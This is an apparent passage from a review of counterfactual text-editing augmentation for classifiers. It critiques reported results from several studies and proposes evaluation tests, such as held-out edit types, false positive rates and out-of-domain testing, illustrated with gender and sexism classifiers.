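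AugGPT is not designed to break spurious correlations, yet it nearly matches *CoBA* on SST-2 and is only 2.4 points behind on Yelp, so most of the improvement may come from more varied text. It is also unclear what the scores measure. Jin and colleagues compare them with published figures for ReAct from a benchmark of methods for detecting unfamiliar text, which is a different task from judging sentiment. A score of 61.2 on Yelp would be very poor for a sentiment classifier, since Kaushik and colleagues' BERT, trained without any edited texts, classified 85% of Yelp reviews correctly.

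Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write edits in six languages, then used the edits to train a multilingual version of BERT. For natural language inference in English, accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 72.2% to between 73.5% and 74.6%, depending on which model wrote the edits. Accuracy on pairs edited by people was 38% before and between 30% and 38% after. Topic classification showed the reverse pattern. When all the training data was in English, accuracy on English texts edited by people rose from 68% to between 82% and 86%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly changed. Every score on the human edits is an even number, which suggests there were only 50 texts per language, so a change of a few points means little.

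Wang and colleagues blame the uneven results mainly on faulty edits. Many edits meant to change a text's topic changed the classifier's answer but not the topic, so the new label was wrong. *Macro* (2026) supports this explanation. Edits from a model without special training lowered accuracy on two topic datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a model trained to write better ones raised it on both. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, but even correctly labeled edits may miss features that matter.

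### Tests for a classifier trained on edits

The most useful comparison is between a classifier trained on edited texts and one trained on the same number of ordinary texts. Without it, evaluators can't separate the effect of the edits from the effect of more data. Evaluators should run three kinds of test on both classifiers, illustrated here with a gender classifier trained on pronoun swaps.

The evaluator should leave at least one kind of edit out of the training data and have different people, or a different language model, write the test edits. Suppose the training edits changed "She" to "He" but left first names alone. "Elizabeth" would then appear with both labels, and the classifier might learn to ignore names. Pairs that differ only in the name, such as "Elizabeth comforted the patients" and "Thomas comforted the patients", would reveal this, but more pronoun swaps would not. The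 evaluator should also report accuracy separately for each kind of edit, because an average can hide a loss like the 14 points on negation.

One test uses texts that contain the words editors changed, but where those words should not decide the label. For example, the subject of "He comforted the patients after she left" is a man, but a classifier that has learned to react to any "she" may get it wrong. For a sexism classifier, the equivalents are posts that mention women approvingly, report abuse or describe the writer's own experience. The evaluator should give the false positive rate alongside F1, and compare the two classifiers at thresholds where they catch the same share of sexist posts.

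Classifiers trained on edited texts can be tested on unedited text from new domains. The gender classifier, for example, could be trained on biographies and tested on letters of recommendation. Testing on several domains is better than testing on one, since a gain on Yelp reviews may not carry over to tweets. If the classifier trained on edits outperforms one trained without them on edited pairs but not on the letters, it has probably learned the editors' habits.
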